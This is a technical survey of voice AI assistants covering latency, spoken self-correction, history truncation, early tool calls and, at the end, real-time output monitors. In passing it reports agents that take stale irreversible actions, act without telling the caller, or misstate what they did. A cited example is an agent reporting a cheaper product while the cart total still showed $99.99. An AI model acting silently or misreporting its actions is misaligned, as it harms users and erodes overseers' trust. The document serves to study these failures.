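Openers are now a standard feature. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 can start with an optional phrase such as "let me check that" and describe its work while tools run. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the user immediately and keeps talking while it makes several tool calls.

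*Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google puts the model's time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, more than three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live. Artificial Analysis lists the same figure and defines it as the average time to the first token of audio. The questions in its test require reasoning, such as deciding whether an argument is valid, and the model answers 98.3% of them correctly. It probably doesn't finish that reasoning in 0.39 seconds, so it must often start talking before it is done.

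An opener can even delay the answer. Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking starts speaking after 1.35 seconds. If the new model needed the same time to think but opened with "Let me work that out", it would speak those words from 0.39 seconds to about 1.9 seconds. The answer would then begin about half a second later than if the model had waited silently. The new model may think faster or use shorter openers, but the published figure isn't enough to tell which.

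LiveKit's *Benchmarks* uses a less misleading measure, the time to the first complete sentence, because a model that opens with a short fragment can look quicker than it is. But a complete sentence can also be filler, such as "Let me check that." As in translation, the words that matter need to be timed separately. On the restaurant call, these are "Saturday" or the question about the number of guests.

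How much people value the quick start is also uncertain. In August, Artificial Analysis reported that preference generally rises as time to first audio falls. On its current leaderboard, the relationship has nearly vanished, with a correlation of only about −0.1 across the 25 models that have both figures. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its high setting takes 2.99 seconds to start but has one of the best preference ratings, 1063, the same as Gemini 3.8 Live. Gemini 4 Live has 949, which implies that people would choose the older, slower 3.1 Flash Live over it about two times in three. This doesn't show that people dislike opening phrases, because the delays come from the reasoning questions and the ratings from live calls, and the models differ in voice and manner as well as speed. Playing people the same answers with and without the opening phrase would test that directly.

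## Correcting what has already been said

A voice assistant that has said "Friday" aloud can correct it only by saying more, and it must first detect that the word is now wrong. Dialogue researchers had a good method for this by 2009.

### Adding, revoking and committing

*A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes a dialogue system as a network of modules that pass small pieces of information, called *incremental units*, to one another. A unit might be a word, an interpretation or a phrase to speak. Each unit carries a confidence score and links to the earlier units from which a module built it.

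A module can *add* a unit, *revoke* one it added earlier, or *commit* to one, which guarantees that the module will never revoke it. This guarantee holds between modules, so a recognizer can commit to a word before the caller hears anything.

In their example, the sound so far fits "four", and then more sound arrives and "forty" fits better. If the restaurant assistant repeats the number of guests, the change spreads like this:

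| | Recognizer | Interpreter | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller is partway through "forty" | Adds "four" | Adds "4 guests", linked to "four" | Adds "a table for four", linked to "4 guests" |
| Caller finishes the word | Revokes "four", adds "forty" | Revokes "4 guests", adds "40 guests" | Revokes "a table for four", adds "a table for forty" |

The recognizer revokes "four" by setting its confidence to a special value, such as zero. Any module that has used the word then revokes its own units that link to it. "Saturday" has no link to "four", so it stays.

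Schlangen and Skantze used this model to build a system that takes down numbers a user dictates. Its recognizer commits to words after two seconds of silence, and its parser commits to a phrase once three words outside the phrase have followed it. After the synthesizer speaks a phrase, it reports this to the module that tracks the conversation, which marks the phrase as committed.

Commitments can therefore also travel backward, from the speaker to the interpreter. Suppose the assistant has played "a table for" when the recognizer changes "four" to "forty". The speaker can still replace the unspoken word, and the caller hears a correct sentence. If "four" has already played, the recognizer's revocation conflicts with the speaker's commitment. Schlangen and Skantze identify this conflict as the point where the system should correct itself, but leave the details to later work. The links give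 the system most of what it needs to do so, because they connect the wrong words to the information that replaced them.

Recognition errors are usually corrected too quickly to cause many such clashes. Clashes are more likely when a caller changes her mind. The interpreter then revokes "Friday" as the day, even though the recognizer transcribed the word correctly.

A full-duplex model has no explicit list of units and links. Xu and colleagues point out that merging the modules makes it harder to locate where a decision was made. The model has to detect the clash from its own context, and it may fail to.

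### Silence, an open correction or a different ending

Suppose the assistant has already said "A table for four" when the user turns out to want forty. It can book for forty without mentioning the mistake, correct itself openly with "sorry, forty", or finish the sentence so that it is true: "A table for four would be too small, so I'm looking for forty."

A new ending is the neatest repair because the caller never hears a false statement, but it works only while the sentence is unfinished. Once a translator has said that the US authorities "are very concerned", the translator can't change this to "dissatisfied" without an obvious correction. A translator also has less freedom than an assistant, because adding a remark about table sizes would attribute to the speaker something they hadn't said. A voice assistant may also fail to steer away from a false opening and instead continue it smoothly,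 as translation models with little input tend to do.

Saying nothing is reasonable if the listener will notice the mistake or will never need the detail. *SPACER* (2025), a dataset of speech errors and repairs, gives the example of a speaker who says that people don't want "the heat of the northeast" instead of "the cold". Someone who knows the region's winters would probably supply the right word. The caller can catch a wrong day because she knows which day she asked for, but she can't catch a wrong closing time or price. Most people listening to a translation can check even less because they don't understand the original.

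An open correction such as "sorry, forty" lasts about 0.6 seconds, and in simultaneous translation the speaker keeps talking during it. The earlier worked example gave a delay of that length a penalty of 1 and a wrong booking a penalty of 100. With those penalties, the assistant should correct itself whenever the chance that silence leads to a wrong booking is above 1%. The wording also matters, because "forty" alone after "four" could sound like a second option.

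Interpreters often shorten and leave things out, which also reduces the need for corrections. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) adds that they ask for a repair when necessary and fix a speaker's slips of the tongue without comment.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) cites a study by Ioannidis in which an interpreter made 49 errors and an AI translator, working from text, made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI translator. An omission can deprive listeners of important information, but an interpreter who leaves out an uncertain figure has nothing to retract later.

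### Whether current systems correct themselves aloud

*RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) tests spoken correction most directly. A small, fast model drafts the first five words of a reply, which take about two seconds to say, and a checker decides whether to speak them. While the draft plays, a stronger model writes the rest, with instructions to continue smoothly if the opening is sound and otherwise to correct it aloud with a phrase such as "wait, I mean".

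The test used 2,000 turns of recorded human speech, with GPT-4.1 as the stronger model. The checker let 1,414 openings through, and people judged 5.4% of them, or about 76, not to make sense in context. In 63.2% of those cases, a language model acting as judge still rated the finished reply acceptable. In the remaining 28 or so, both the opening and the reply were judged bad.

That is a fairly good recovery rate, but the judge read the replies as text, and Mai and Liang did not run a study with listeners. The figure also doesn't separate explicit corrections from sentences that the model steered to a sensible end. Mai and Liang advise against using the system in medicine or law without further safeguards, because a caller can hear an error before the model repairs it.

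Another experiment in the same paper suggests that repairing a bad opening is a poor substitute for holding it back. The table shows that when GPT-4.1 answered alone, with no drafted opening, 9.8% of its replies had noticeable problems.

| Length of opening | Every draft spoken | Checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 words | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| 7 words | 16.6% | 10.5% |

With the checker off, the replies got worse as the opening got longer.

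*KAME* (2025) adds a text stream to Moshi's design, which a stronger model uses to send improved versions of the answer while the voice model is talking. The voice model can in principle change course in the middle of a sentence. Mai and Liang tried the released version on 1,000 conversational prompts, and it averaged 2.49 out of 5, and 2.74 even on the 578 prompts where the transcript and the guidance were both clean. KAME's developers trained that version for reasoning questions, so the test is unfair to the design, but it does show that a voice model can receive a good answer and still say something else.

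If the assistant discovers its error after it has finished talking, it has to speak up without a prompt to correct it. Models are bad at this even when the error is someone else's. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played monologues, some containing a false fact or a hazard, to five families of models. The models were far more likely to speak when addressed, or when there was silence, than in response to a false fact or hazard. Giving them permission to interrupt didn't close the gap. They probably wouldn't be much quicker to interrupt a caller about their own mistakes, though the experiment didn't test that.

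The evidence is even thinner for simultaneous translation. Fantinuoli argues that current systems have no principled way of managing errors. When the input is unclear, they typically output the most probable translation without signaling doubt. Ding compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters on a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak and a live interview with Dario Amodei. The best system reached the upper human range on meaning in the speech, but none came close to the stronger interpreters in the interview. The systems also tended to reproduce the speaker's hesitations and false starts. But Ding scored the final text on the screen, so the study can't show whether any system corrects itself aloud. Training on clean translations probably gives a model few examples of translators correcting themselves.

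### What the caller heard and what the model has on record

An assistant can correct an error sensibly only if it has a record of which words the caller heard. When the caller interrupts, seconds of buffered speech may go unheard. If the model's history still contains the whole reply, its next turn can refer to words the caller never heard.

Suppose the assistant has prepared this reply, which takes 5.4 seconds to say: "Saturday at seven is free. There's a ten-dollar deposit each, which we can't refund. Shall I book it?" After 1.5 seconds, just as the assistant finishes the word "free", the caller says, "Perfect, there are four of us."

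| Model's history of its own reply | How the caller's words look | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | She accepts the deposit and the booking | Books the table and charges $40 |
| "Saturday at seven is free" | She likes the time | Explains the deposit, then asks |

If the history isn't cut to what the caller heard, the model reasons correctly from a false record and takes a payment she never agreed to. She has no reason to object, because she hasn't heard about a deposit.

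OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, the guide to its voice interface, explains how to cut the history. The procedure depends on the connection:

1. Over WebRTC, the usual connection for browsers, and over SIP, which telephone systems use, OpenAI's server manages the queue of audio. It knows how much has played, and when the user interrupts it removes the rest from the history automatically.
2. Over a WebSocket, the developer's own program plays the audio. The server signals that the user has started speaking, and the program has to stop playback, note how much has played and send a truncation message with that figure, here 1,500 milliseconds.

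A developer who forgets the last step is left with the uncut history. The cut also applies only to the audio. OpenAI can't match its transcript to the sound precisely enough to supply a shortened version, and its reference pages say that truncation deletes the transcript on the server. A developer who keeps a written log therefore has to find the stopping point some other way. AI Engineer's *Voice and Real-Time AI*, a guide for developers, warns against keeping 28% of the text because 28% of the audio has played. Words differ in length and speech has pauses, so the two percentages can differ.

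Other tools track playback in different ways. LiveKit discards unplayed audio so that the agent's context matches what the user heard, according to an answer on its forum in *Livekit interrupt logic*. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, can add words to the conversation history as they play, if the speech synthesizer supplies a time for each word. Twilio's phone service returns a marker when it finishes playing a piece of audio. But it also returns any outstanding markers when a developer clears the queue, so, as AI Engineer points out, a returned marker alone doesn't prove that the caller heard anything.

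Even if the history is cut exactly where playback stopped, it includes slightly more than the caller took in. GPT-Realtime-2.1 needs about 0.3 seconds to stop after an interruption and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live about 0.7, so one or two more words play while the caller is talking. A bug report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, describes a worse case, in which the user is already speaking when the model's turn begins. The server never signals an interruption, and the reply plays to the end. The history would then correctly show that every word played, even though the caller talked over them. It is safer for an assistant to treat a partly played sentence as unheard. Repeating the sentence about the deposit takes a few seconds, while skipping it could cost the caller $40.

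Cutting the history hasn't always worked. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about an older model, a developer describes asking the assistant for three facts and interrupting it before it had given the first. It resumed with the third. The developer's program had sent the truncation message, but the transcript still held the first two facts. Another developer reported that when the model was interrupted at 5 while counting, it said it had reached a number in the 20s or 30s.

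Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *What Did I Just Say?*, turned this kind of check into a test. They interrupted models that were counting, reciting the weekdays or spelling words, then asked questions such as which item came last. An answer counted as right only if it matched the audio that had played.

| | Right about its own speech |
|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 30.3% |
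| Doubao Realtime | 2.3% |
| Moshi | 2.2% |
| Their model without its own speech as input | 7.8% |
| Their model with its own speech as input | 73.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the models share the same training data and differ in one respect. Every 40 milliseconds, the better model receives the user's speech and also whatever part of its own speech has just played. Schlangen and Skantze's synthesizer sent a similar report in 2009, but the new model has to learn how to use it.

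The gap to the commercial models is less certain, since Zhou and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of counting and spelling exercises used in the test. The commercial scores may also depend partly on how the test program cut the history. Zhou and colleagues' model responded to only 60% of ordinary interruptions, compared with 83% for the version that didn't receive its own speech.

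### Whether a quick correction undoes the error

Correcting an early mistake within a second or two prevents harm only if the caller hears the correction. If the assistant says "Friday at seven is booked. Sorry, Saturday", and the caller says "Great, thanks" after "booked" and hangs up, she has heard only the error. A conversation history that isn't cut at the point where she hung up would still include the correction.

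Even when people hear a correction, the first version can still affect them. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In experiments published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire afterwards. This was as common when the correction came immediately as when it came later. A correction that offered another cause for the fire worked better.

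The effect is probably weaker for a corrected day than for a corrected explanation, such as why a payment failed or what a symptom might mean. The paint and gas explained the fire, so removing them from the report left the fire without a cause, whereas changing a restaurant booking from "Friday" to "Saturday" leaves no such gap.

Replaced words can still affect listeners even when the correction comes within the same sentence, though. Ellen Lau and Fernanda Ferreira (2005) played people sentences in which the speaker swapped one verb for another, as in "the little girl chosen, uh, selected for the role". The discarded verb still influenced how listeners judged the grammar of the rest of the sentence. The effect was small and doesn't show that listeners would act on the wrong information, and neither experiment used a voice assistant. But both are evidence against the idea that a prompt correction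 fully undoes the effect of what the listener first heard.

The harm also depends on what the listener does before the correction arrives, such as writing "Friday" in her diary. For details like this, the assistant can repeat only the final version at the end of the call: "So that's Saturday at seven, for four." This takes about three seconds and gives her a last chance to check what she wrote.

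## Acting before the request is finished

When an agent has to look something up, the user waits for the tool as well as the model. Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Stream RAG*, gave a voice model access to web search and a database of facts. The model's share of correct answers rose from 11% to 26%, but it took 5.9 seconds to start answering, up from about 1.3. Of the 5.9 seconds, writing the search query took 0.6, fetching the results 2.8 and starting the answer 2.5.

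People take several seconds to ask for something and often say the important words early. If the agent sends its query as soon as it has those words, the search runs while the user is still talking, and the wait is shorter. Commercial systems already do this. Among the six that Lin and colleagues tested, Grok called a tool before the user had finished in 41.6% of cases, Gemini Live 3.1 in 16.9% and GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. Deepgram's agent also does so by default.

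### Preparing a call, sending it and its effect

An agent *prepares* a call by writing out the function and its details, such as "book a table, Friday, seven". It *sends* the call by passing it to the restaurant's booking system. The call *takes effect* when that system makes a change, such as reserving the table. Xu and colleagues point out that many tests check only the preparation. A well-formed call may still lack the right permission, fail when the receiving system runs it, or change the wrong thing.

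A prepared call is only text, so the agent can rewrite it freely. The risk comes when the call takes effect. *RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) uses the term *stale execution* for a call that takes effect with details the user has since replaced. It counts as an error even if the agent then makes the right call, because the restaurant now holds a Friday table that the user no longer wants.

How much an agent can safely do early depends on how much time passes between sending a call and its effect, and on whether anyone can reverse it:

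| Class of tool | Restaurant example | What the agent can do while the caller is talking |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | List Friday's free tables | Send the call, and ignore the result if the day changes |
| Can be cancelled within a window | Request a table that the restaurant confirms a few seconds later | Send the call, and cancel or change it before the window closes |
| Cannot be undone | Charge a non-refundable deposit | Prepare the call, and hold it until the request is final |

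A function's name doesn't determine its class. Booking a table belongs in the middle row at a restaurant with a short confirmation delay, and in the bottom row at one that charges for every cancellation. Someone who knows each provider's terms therefore has to classify the tools by hand, and a mistake can make a real action run at the wrong time.

### Searching while the user talks

Arora and colleagues tried two ways of searching early. In the simpler one, the model writes and sends a query after every block of audio, so several searches run in parallel. When the user stops, the system compares the early searches with the one for the full question. If an early web search found the same top five documents, or an early database query returned the same facts, the system uses that search and stops the later ones. The check is quick because most of the delay comes from cutting the documents into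 pieces and ranking them. This method needed no training and cut the time spent on tools by 10.7%.

The other version trains the model to choose when to search. After each block, the model receives the speech so far and its latest query, then writes either a new query or a marker to keep the old one. A new query stops the old search, so only one runs at a time. This version saved about 21% of tool time on synthetic speech and 53% on recordings of people, where silence at the end of the recording gave the search a longer head start.

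Without the final comparison, the model has to recover from its own mistakes. For the question "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", it misrecognized the opening sounds of the name as "Red Bull", searched for that company's founder, and then kept signaling that no new query was needed. Its previous query had always been right during training, so it had never learned to replace a wrong one. Arora and colleagues put a wrong previous query into a tenth of the training examples, which raised accuracy on written answers from 36.5% to 39.8%, level with searching only after the question ends. A caller who asks for Friday and then says "no, Saturday" creates a harder problem, because the query for Friday was correct when the agent sent it.

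### Holding sensitive calls until the end

Stream RAG only looks things up. Hooper and colleagues extended early calls to tools that change something, with an idea from computer processors, which prepare a write to memory early but hold it back until they are sure that the instruction counts. Their system follows three rules:

1. Every call has a number. To change a call, the model writes a new one with the same number, and to drop it, the model writes a removal command.
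2. Calls that only read run immediately. If the model later changes one, the system discards its result, unless the result has already entered the model's context, and cancels any calls that depended on it.
3. Calls that change something wait for a *commit point*. It comes when the request is complete and the model either issues a call with a new, higher number or pauses, which the system takes as a sign that it has finished editing.

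The table shows how these rules apply to the restaurant request word by word, with each word taking 0.3 seconds and no pause before "no". The agent has one tool that lists a day's free tables and another that books one. As in the earlier example, the end-of-turn detector needs 0.7 seconds of silence.

| Newest word | Time | What the model writes | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, a, table, for | 0.3–1.2 s | Pause | Waits |
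| Friday | 1.5 s | Call 1: list Friday's tables | Runs call 1 |
| at | 1.8 s | Pause | Waits |
| seven | 2.1 s | Call 2: book Friday at seven | Holds call 2 |
| no | 2.4 s | Pause | Still holds call 2 |
| Saturday | 2.7 s | Call 1: list Saturday's tables. Call 2: book Saturday at seven | Runs the new call 1, overwrites call 2 |
| (silence) | 3.4 s | Pause | Sends call 2 once Saturday's list is back |

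The system never sends the Friday booking. In Hooper and colleagues' simulated tests, a tool took between 0.5 and 1 second to respond. If the model's own computing time is left out, the agent therefore sends the Saturday booking 0.5 to 0.7 seconds sooner than if it had waited until the end of the turn to start looking.

With the same delays, Friday's list of tables comes back between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, before the caller says "Saturday". By then the list is in the model's context, so the system can't discard it and the model has to ignore it. The commit point also still depends on the end-of-turn detector, so a long enough pause after "seven" lets the Friday booking go through.

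The speedups that Hooper and colleagues report came from fluent requests read by a speech synthesizer. They also had 24 people speak their own requests to a laptop assistant, with hesitations and changes of mind, and kept 177 of them. They ran the two three-billion-parameter models on these:

| | Waits for the full request | Acts early |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% correct, 9.3 s | 13.6% correct, 14.3 s |
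| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.2% correct, 5.6 s | 15.3% correct, 9.3 s |

On natural speech, which voice agents have to handle, acting early made both models slower and less accurate because they got stuck repeating the same action. The times are averages over only ten requests, and a larger model would probably do better.

### Cancelling before the deadline

Holding every sensitive call until the request is finished wastes time when the receiving service would accept a cancellation. Hu and Wang's system, RASSG, uses that time as follows.

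1. The speech recognizer updates its transcript every 0.96 seconds. When three updates in a row give the same details, RASSG sends the call.
2. While the call runs, a small neural network estimates the chance p that its details will turn out to be wrong. It works from the wording so far, the pauses and the recognizer's confidence.
3. If the user gives a new detail in time, RASSG changes the call and keeps whatever work the tool has already done that still applies.
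4. If no new detail has come by the last moment at which a cancellation would still get through, RASSG cancels when

p · (cost of a stale action) > (cost of cancelling) + (1 − p) · (cost of the lost progress)

The deadline for cancelling a call is when the cancellation window closes or the tool finishes, whichever comes first. The inequality is similar to the commitment rule given earlier, but it applies to cancelling a call rather than issuing one.

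Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong booking costs 100, cancelling costs 5 and the tool has done work worth 2. RASSG then cancels if p is above about 7%. If a wrong booking costs only 10, the threshold rises to about 58%. The network doesn't need to predict the new day, so "no" alone can be enough to stop the booking.

For the restaurant request as spoken above, RASSG would send nothing for Friday. The recognizer's updates come at 0.96, 1.92 and 2.88 seconds, and only the one at 1.92 contains "Friday" without "Saturday". The caller would have to pause for more than a second before "no" to trigger a Friday booking.

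Hu and Wang tested the system on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which the speaker corrects a detail. Simulated tools ran on a fixed clock. The delay runs from the moment the speaker has given the final detail:

| | Stale actions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of speech | 0.6% | 8.7 s |
| Send the first guess, replace it when the detail changes | 50.0% | 3.5 s |
| RASSG | 3.2% | 3.7 s |
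| RASSG without its early cancellations | 49.9% | 4.4 s |
| RASSG with four matching updates instead of three | 0.9% | 4.5 s |

The second row is an adaptation of Hooper and colleagues' method with the hold on sensitive tools switched off. With the hold on, the method would behave like the first row in this test. Holding seems to be safest, and RASSG seems to give up a little of that safety to save five seconds.

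Requiring a fourth matching update reduces stale actions by 2.3 percentage points and adds 0.77 seconds of delay. This is worthwhile if a stale action is worse than about 34 seconds of waiting. But every speaker in this test changes a detail. If only one caller in ten did, and the extra delay stayed the same, the break-even point would be about 340 seconds. The earlier worked example treated a wrong booking as equivalent to 60 seconds of delay, so the fourth update would be worthwhile in the test but not with one caller in ten. The right setting therefore depends on how often a restaurant's callers change their minds, which is easy to count.

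Results on recorded human speech were much worse. On Lin and colleagues' 100 recordings, RASSG acted on stale or wrong details in 57% of cases, and even waiting for the end of speech gave 40%. Most of these failures occurred because the small language model that turned the transcript into a call often got the final request wrong. When the model got it right, RASSG still took stale actions in 32% of cases, compared with 50% for a simpler rule that sends a call after two matching updates and doesn't cancel calls based on a forecast. RASSG also has to know each tool's running time and cancellation window in advance, and few real services publish either.

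### Letting the full request overrule early work

Hooper and colleagues' system interrupts the model whenever new words arrive, and SHANKS stops the model's reasoning at the end of each chunk of speech. Either system can cut the model off halfway through writing a tool call. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets each piece of work finish. Every half second, a new run of a model called the Thinker reads the latest transcript and all the work finished so far. Each run can reason, call tools or do nothing, and up to two runs can overlap.

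When the user stops speaking, the system cancels all unfinished work. It passes the complete request and the finished results to a second model, the Responder, with instructions to reject anything that later speech contradicts, reuse the results that still fit and make the remaining calls.

Zhang and colleagues also used the recordings of Lin and colleagues. The other systems here are a version of SHANKS and three cascades that start work only after the user stops. All of them used the same model to write the answer:

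| | Requests passed | Final answer begins, after the end of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat Thinking | 65% | 4.4 s |
| SHANKS-style | 57% | 6.9 s |
| Pipecat | 63% | 8.1 s |
| Hugging Face Speech-to-Speech | 75% | 8.4 s |
| LiveKit | 67% | 8.5 s |

Heartbeat Thinking answered in about half the time of the cascades, but it passed ten fewer requests than the best of them. Its pass rate may also be inflated, since the scoring penalizes wrong or extra calls by the Responder but not by the Thinker. On a separate test of factual questions, it reused early searches in 62% of cases, three times as often as the SHANKS-style system, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

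In 70.6% of the recordings where the user revised the request, the system replaced an outdated call with a correct one before the user had finished. But the Responder can overrule only an interpretation, not an action already taken. In one recording, a user asked for a coffee maker and then gave a budget of $50. The Thinker had put a $99.99 machine in the shopping cart before hearing the budget. The system then found one for $40 and told the user that it had added the cheaper product, while quoting the cart total of $99.99. The early search could be corrected without harm, but adding to the cart belonged in a different class of tool, and the design did not delay it until the request was complete.

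### Searching early on a phone

In *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by running only web searches early. Their assistant runs on a Samsung phone, where the language model is too slow to reason during speech, so handwritten rules guess which searches to run. The rules check the transcript after six words, then after every five more, and whenever the user pauses for 0.3 seconds. They split it at words such as "and" and "then", match each part to one of 12 topics, such as weather or exchange rates, and start a search for each match.

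When the user stops, the system puts the finished results straight into the language model's prompt. If the model still issues a search, the system first checks its stored results for a match and runs the search normally if there is none. When a guess is wrong, the user therefore waits about as long as if the system had made no guesses.

On 100 ordinary requests, the median time from the end of speech to the first sound fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. The slowest 1% of replies took at least 15.1 seconds, down from at least 19.8. In an ablation that searched early but left the results out of the prompt, the median was 6.03 seconds, slightly worse than the original 5.79, because the model still had to work out which tool to call.

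The prompt also improved the model's choice of tools. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and unnecessary calls, rose from 44.8% to 60.6%. Jung and colleagues think the extra information helps such a small model.

They wrote another 24 requests with corrections, retractions and changes of topic. The rules started 21 searches on these, and all 21 were wasted.

### Whether looking something up is harmless

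Jung and colleagues answer that such waste matters little, because a search can't change the user's calendar or alarms. Hooper and colleagues likewise mark every read-only tool as safe to run early. This reasoning holds for a list of Friday's free tables, but it leaves out three drawbacks of running other lookups early.

A tool call can disclose private information in its query. The phone assistant sends its searches to Exa, an outside company. If a user says "Find me a clinic that treats..." and names a condition, then adds "no, forget it", the assistant has already sent the condition's name, and cancelling the search can't undo that, so the assistant is committed as soon as it sends the call. The reply can also disclose private information, because an agent that fetches an account's details as soon as it hears a customer number may do so before it has checked who is calling.

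Lookups can also cost money, because search services usually charge per query. The simpler version of Stream RAG sends a query after every block of audio. The waste can be small on ordinary requests, where the finished phone system made only five searches that it didn't use. Credit checks are a worse kind of lookup, because they can leave a mark on the applicant's file.

The last problem is a wrong result in the model's context. In 4.0% of Zhang and colleagues' recordings, the system made the correct call but its answer still used an outdated or mistaken result. On the phone, the 24 difficult requests had a "false read" rate of 12.3%, which counts answers that used a search result when the request needed none. The small model's reliance on whatever is in its prompt raised its F1 score but probably hurts it here, because it will also use outdated results such as Friday's tables.

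Removing the outdated result before the model answers would be safer than asking the model to ignore it, but the model then has to reprocess everything that came after the deleted text. The extra processing is worthwhile for details that the answer will state as fact, such as a date or a total.

### Tests with a change of mind

In tests by Lin and colleagues, some commercial systems made wrong calls because they acted before the user had finished. In one test, a user asked for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changed the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the user had finished. Grok sent its call even earlier, also with the wrong details. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the user finished and was the only system to get both the calls and the spoken answer right.

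Waiting for the user to finish doesn't guarantee a correct action. The cascade sent its first call 1.79 seconds after the user had finished but still searched for Rome, because its speech recognizer had finalized the transcript before the correction arrived. Ultravox acted early without getting the request wrong. It called its tools 0.18 seconds before the user finished, with the right details, although it had already started talking over the user.

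*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* reports later runs on the same recordings that help separate the two causes. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which takes turns and so can't call a tool too early, chose the right tools 97% of the time but got their details right only 72.5% of the time. It passed 65% of requests, compared with 61% for GPT-Realtime. If premature calls were the main cause of failure, a system that never makes them should beat GPT-Realtime by far more than four points. Much of the difficulty seems to be working out what a hesitant speaker finally wants.

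Some systems also act without telling the user. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the 100 recordings, but it still called tools in 86% of those cases. A caller who hears silence will probably repeat the request, and she can't correct a booking she doesn't know about.

### How often voice agents complete the task

In their survey of voice agents, Xu and colleagues gathered success rates from tests that measure quite different things:

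| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DuplexSLA, 900 tool calls | Right function and details | 85.6%, with a delay of 0.65 s |
| A cascade on the same calls | Right function and details | 91.3%, with a delay of 2.77 s |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime | Exactly the right calls for a hesitant spoken request | 60% |
| τ-Voice, clear audio | The company's database ends up in the right state | 31–51% |
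| τ-Voice, realistic audio | The same | 26–38% |

DuplexSLA is a full-duplex model that produces speech and tool calls on a shared 160-millisecond clock. It scores six points lower than the cascade in exchange for answering two seconds sooner. The other rows use different tasks as well as different standards of success, so the drop in scores down the table doesn't measure how many correct calls fail to have the right effect.

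τ-Voice is the test closest to a real customer service line. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, had simulated callers bring 278 problems about shop orders, flights and phone plans to voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agent had to follow the company's rules, and a task counted only if the agent left the database as it should be and told the caller what was needed. GPT-5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85%. The realistic version added accents, street noise, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room.

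Ray and colleagues checked 91 failures by hand and traced 79 to 90% of them to the agent rather than the simulated caller. The systems also had trouble staying silent. xAI's model completed slightly more tasks than the others but had the highest interruption rate, 84%. Accents reduced its performance by 38% relative to clear audio but barely affected Google's model.

The three models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer voice models come closer to text performance. In tests by the NVIDIA team that built the frontend-backend system, GPT-Realtime-2 completed 68.1% of tasks on EVA-Bench, another customer service test, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.2 in text. The smaller GPT-Realtime-mini completed 37.1%. The ten-point gap between GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-5.2 is far smaller than the 34 to 54 points in τ-Voice, though the tests differ. GPT-Realtime-2 still failed nearly a third of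 its tasks, which is a strong reason to hold back any early call that it can't reverse.

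## Overseeing output that is released within a second

Holding back a booking protects the restaurant's diary, but an assistant can also do harm through what it says. Suppose a caller asks for Saturday at seven and the model drafts a reply that begins, "Saturday at seven is taken, but I can give you the number of the guest who booked it, which is..." The first ten words are harmless, but from the twenty-first word on, the assistant would be reading out a stranger's phone number.

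A *monitor* is a separate model, rule or person that checks output and can hold or stop it. It faces much the same problem as a translator, because it has to act before it has the whole reply. At each moment it can release the next words, hold them until it has read more, or stop the reply. If it releases them too early, the caller hears the number, and if it holds them too long, the caller hears silence.

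Waiting for another word can delay a monitor far less than a translator, though. A translator waits for a person, who takes about 0.3 seconds to say a word, while a monitor often waits for a language model, which writes a word in about 0.016 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

### The broadcast delay

A *hold* is a delay between when output is ready and when the system releases it. Live radio call-in shows have used holds for decades. The station broadcasts several seconds behind the studio, so a producer can hear a whole sentence before the audience hears any of it. If a caller swears, the producer presses a button to cut those seconds from the broadcast.

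Callers to a radio show hear the studio over the phone without the broadcast delay. Hosts ask them to turn their radios off because it is hard to hold a conversation while hearing everything again several seconds late. Delaying output therefore suits listeners who don't reply. An audience following a translated speech might accept two more seconds on top of a lag of four or five, but someone booking a table by phone would notice two extra seconds before every reply.

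### The time budget

An assistant that writes its reply as text before speaking can hide most of the hold. Suppose it speaks 2.5 words a second, a little slower than the callers in the earlier examples, so that a 50-word reply takes 20 seconds to say. The text model needs about 65 tokens for that reply, or 0.8 seconds at 80 tokens a second. A monitor checks every ten words and takes 0.1 seconds each time. These are the times in seconds, leaving out speech synthesis, which can run during the check:

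| Words | Written | Checked | Spoken from | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 4.26 | 3.8 |
| 21–30 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 8.26 | 7.7 |
| 31–40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 12.26 | 11.5 |
| 41–50 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 16.26 | 15.4 |

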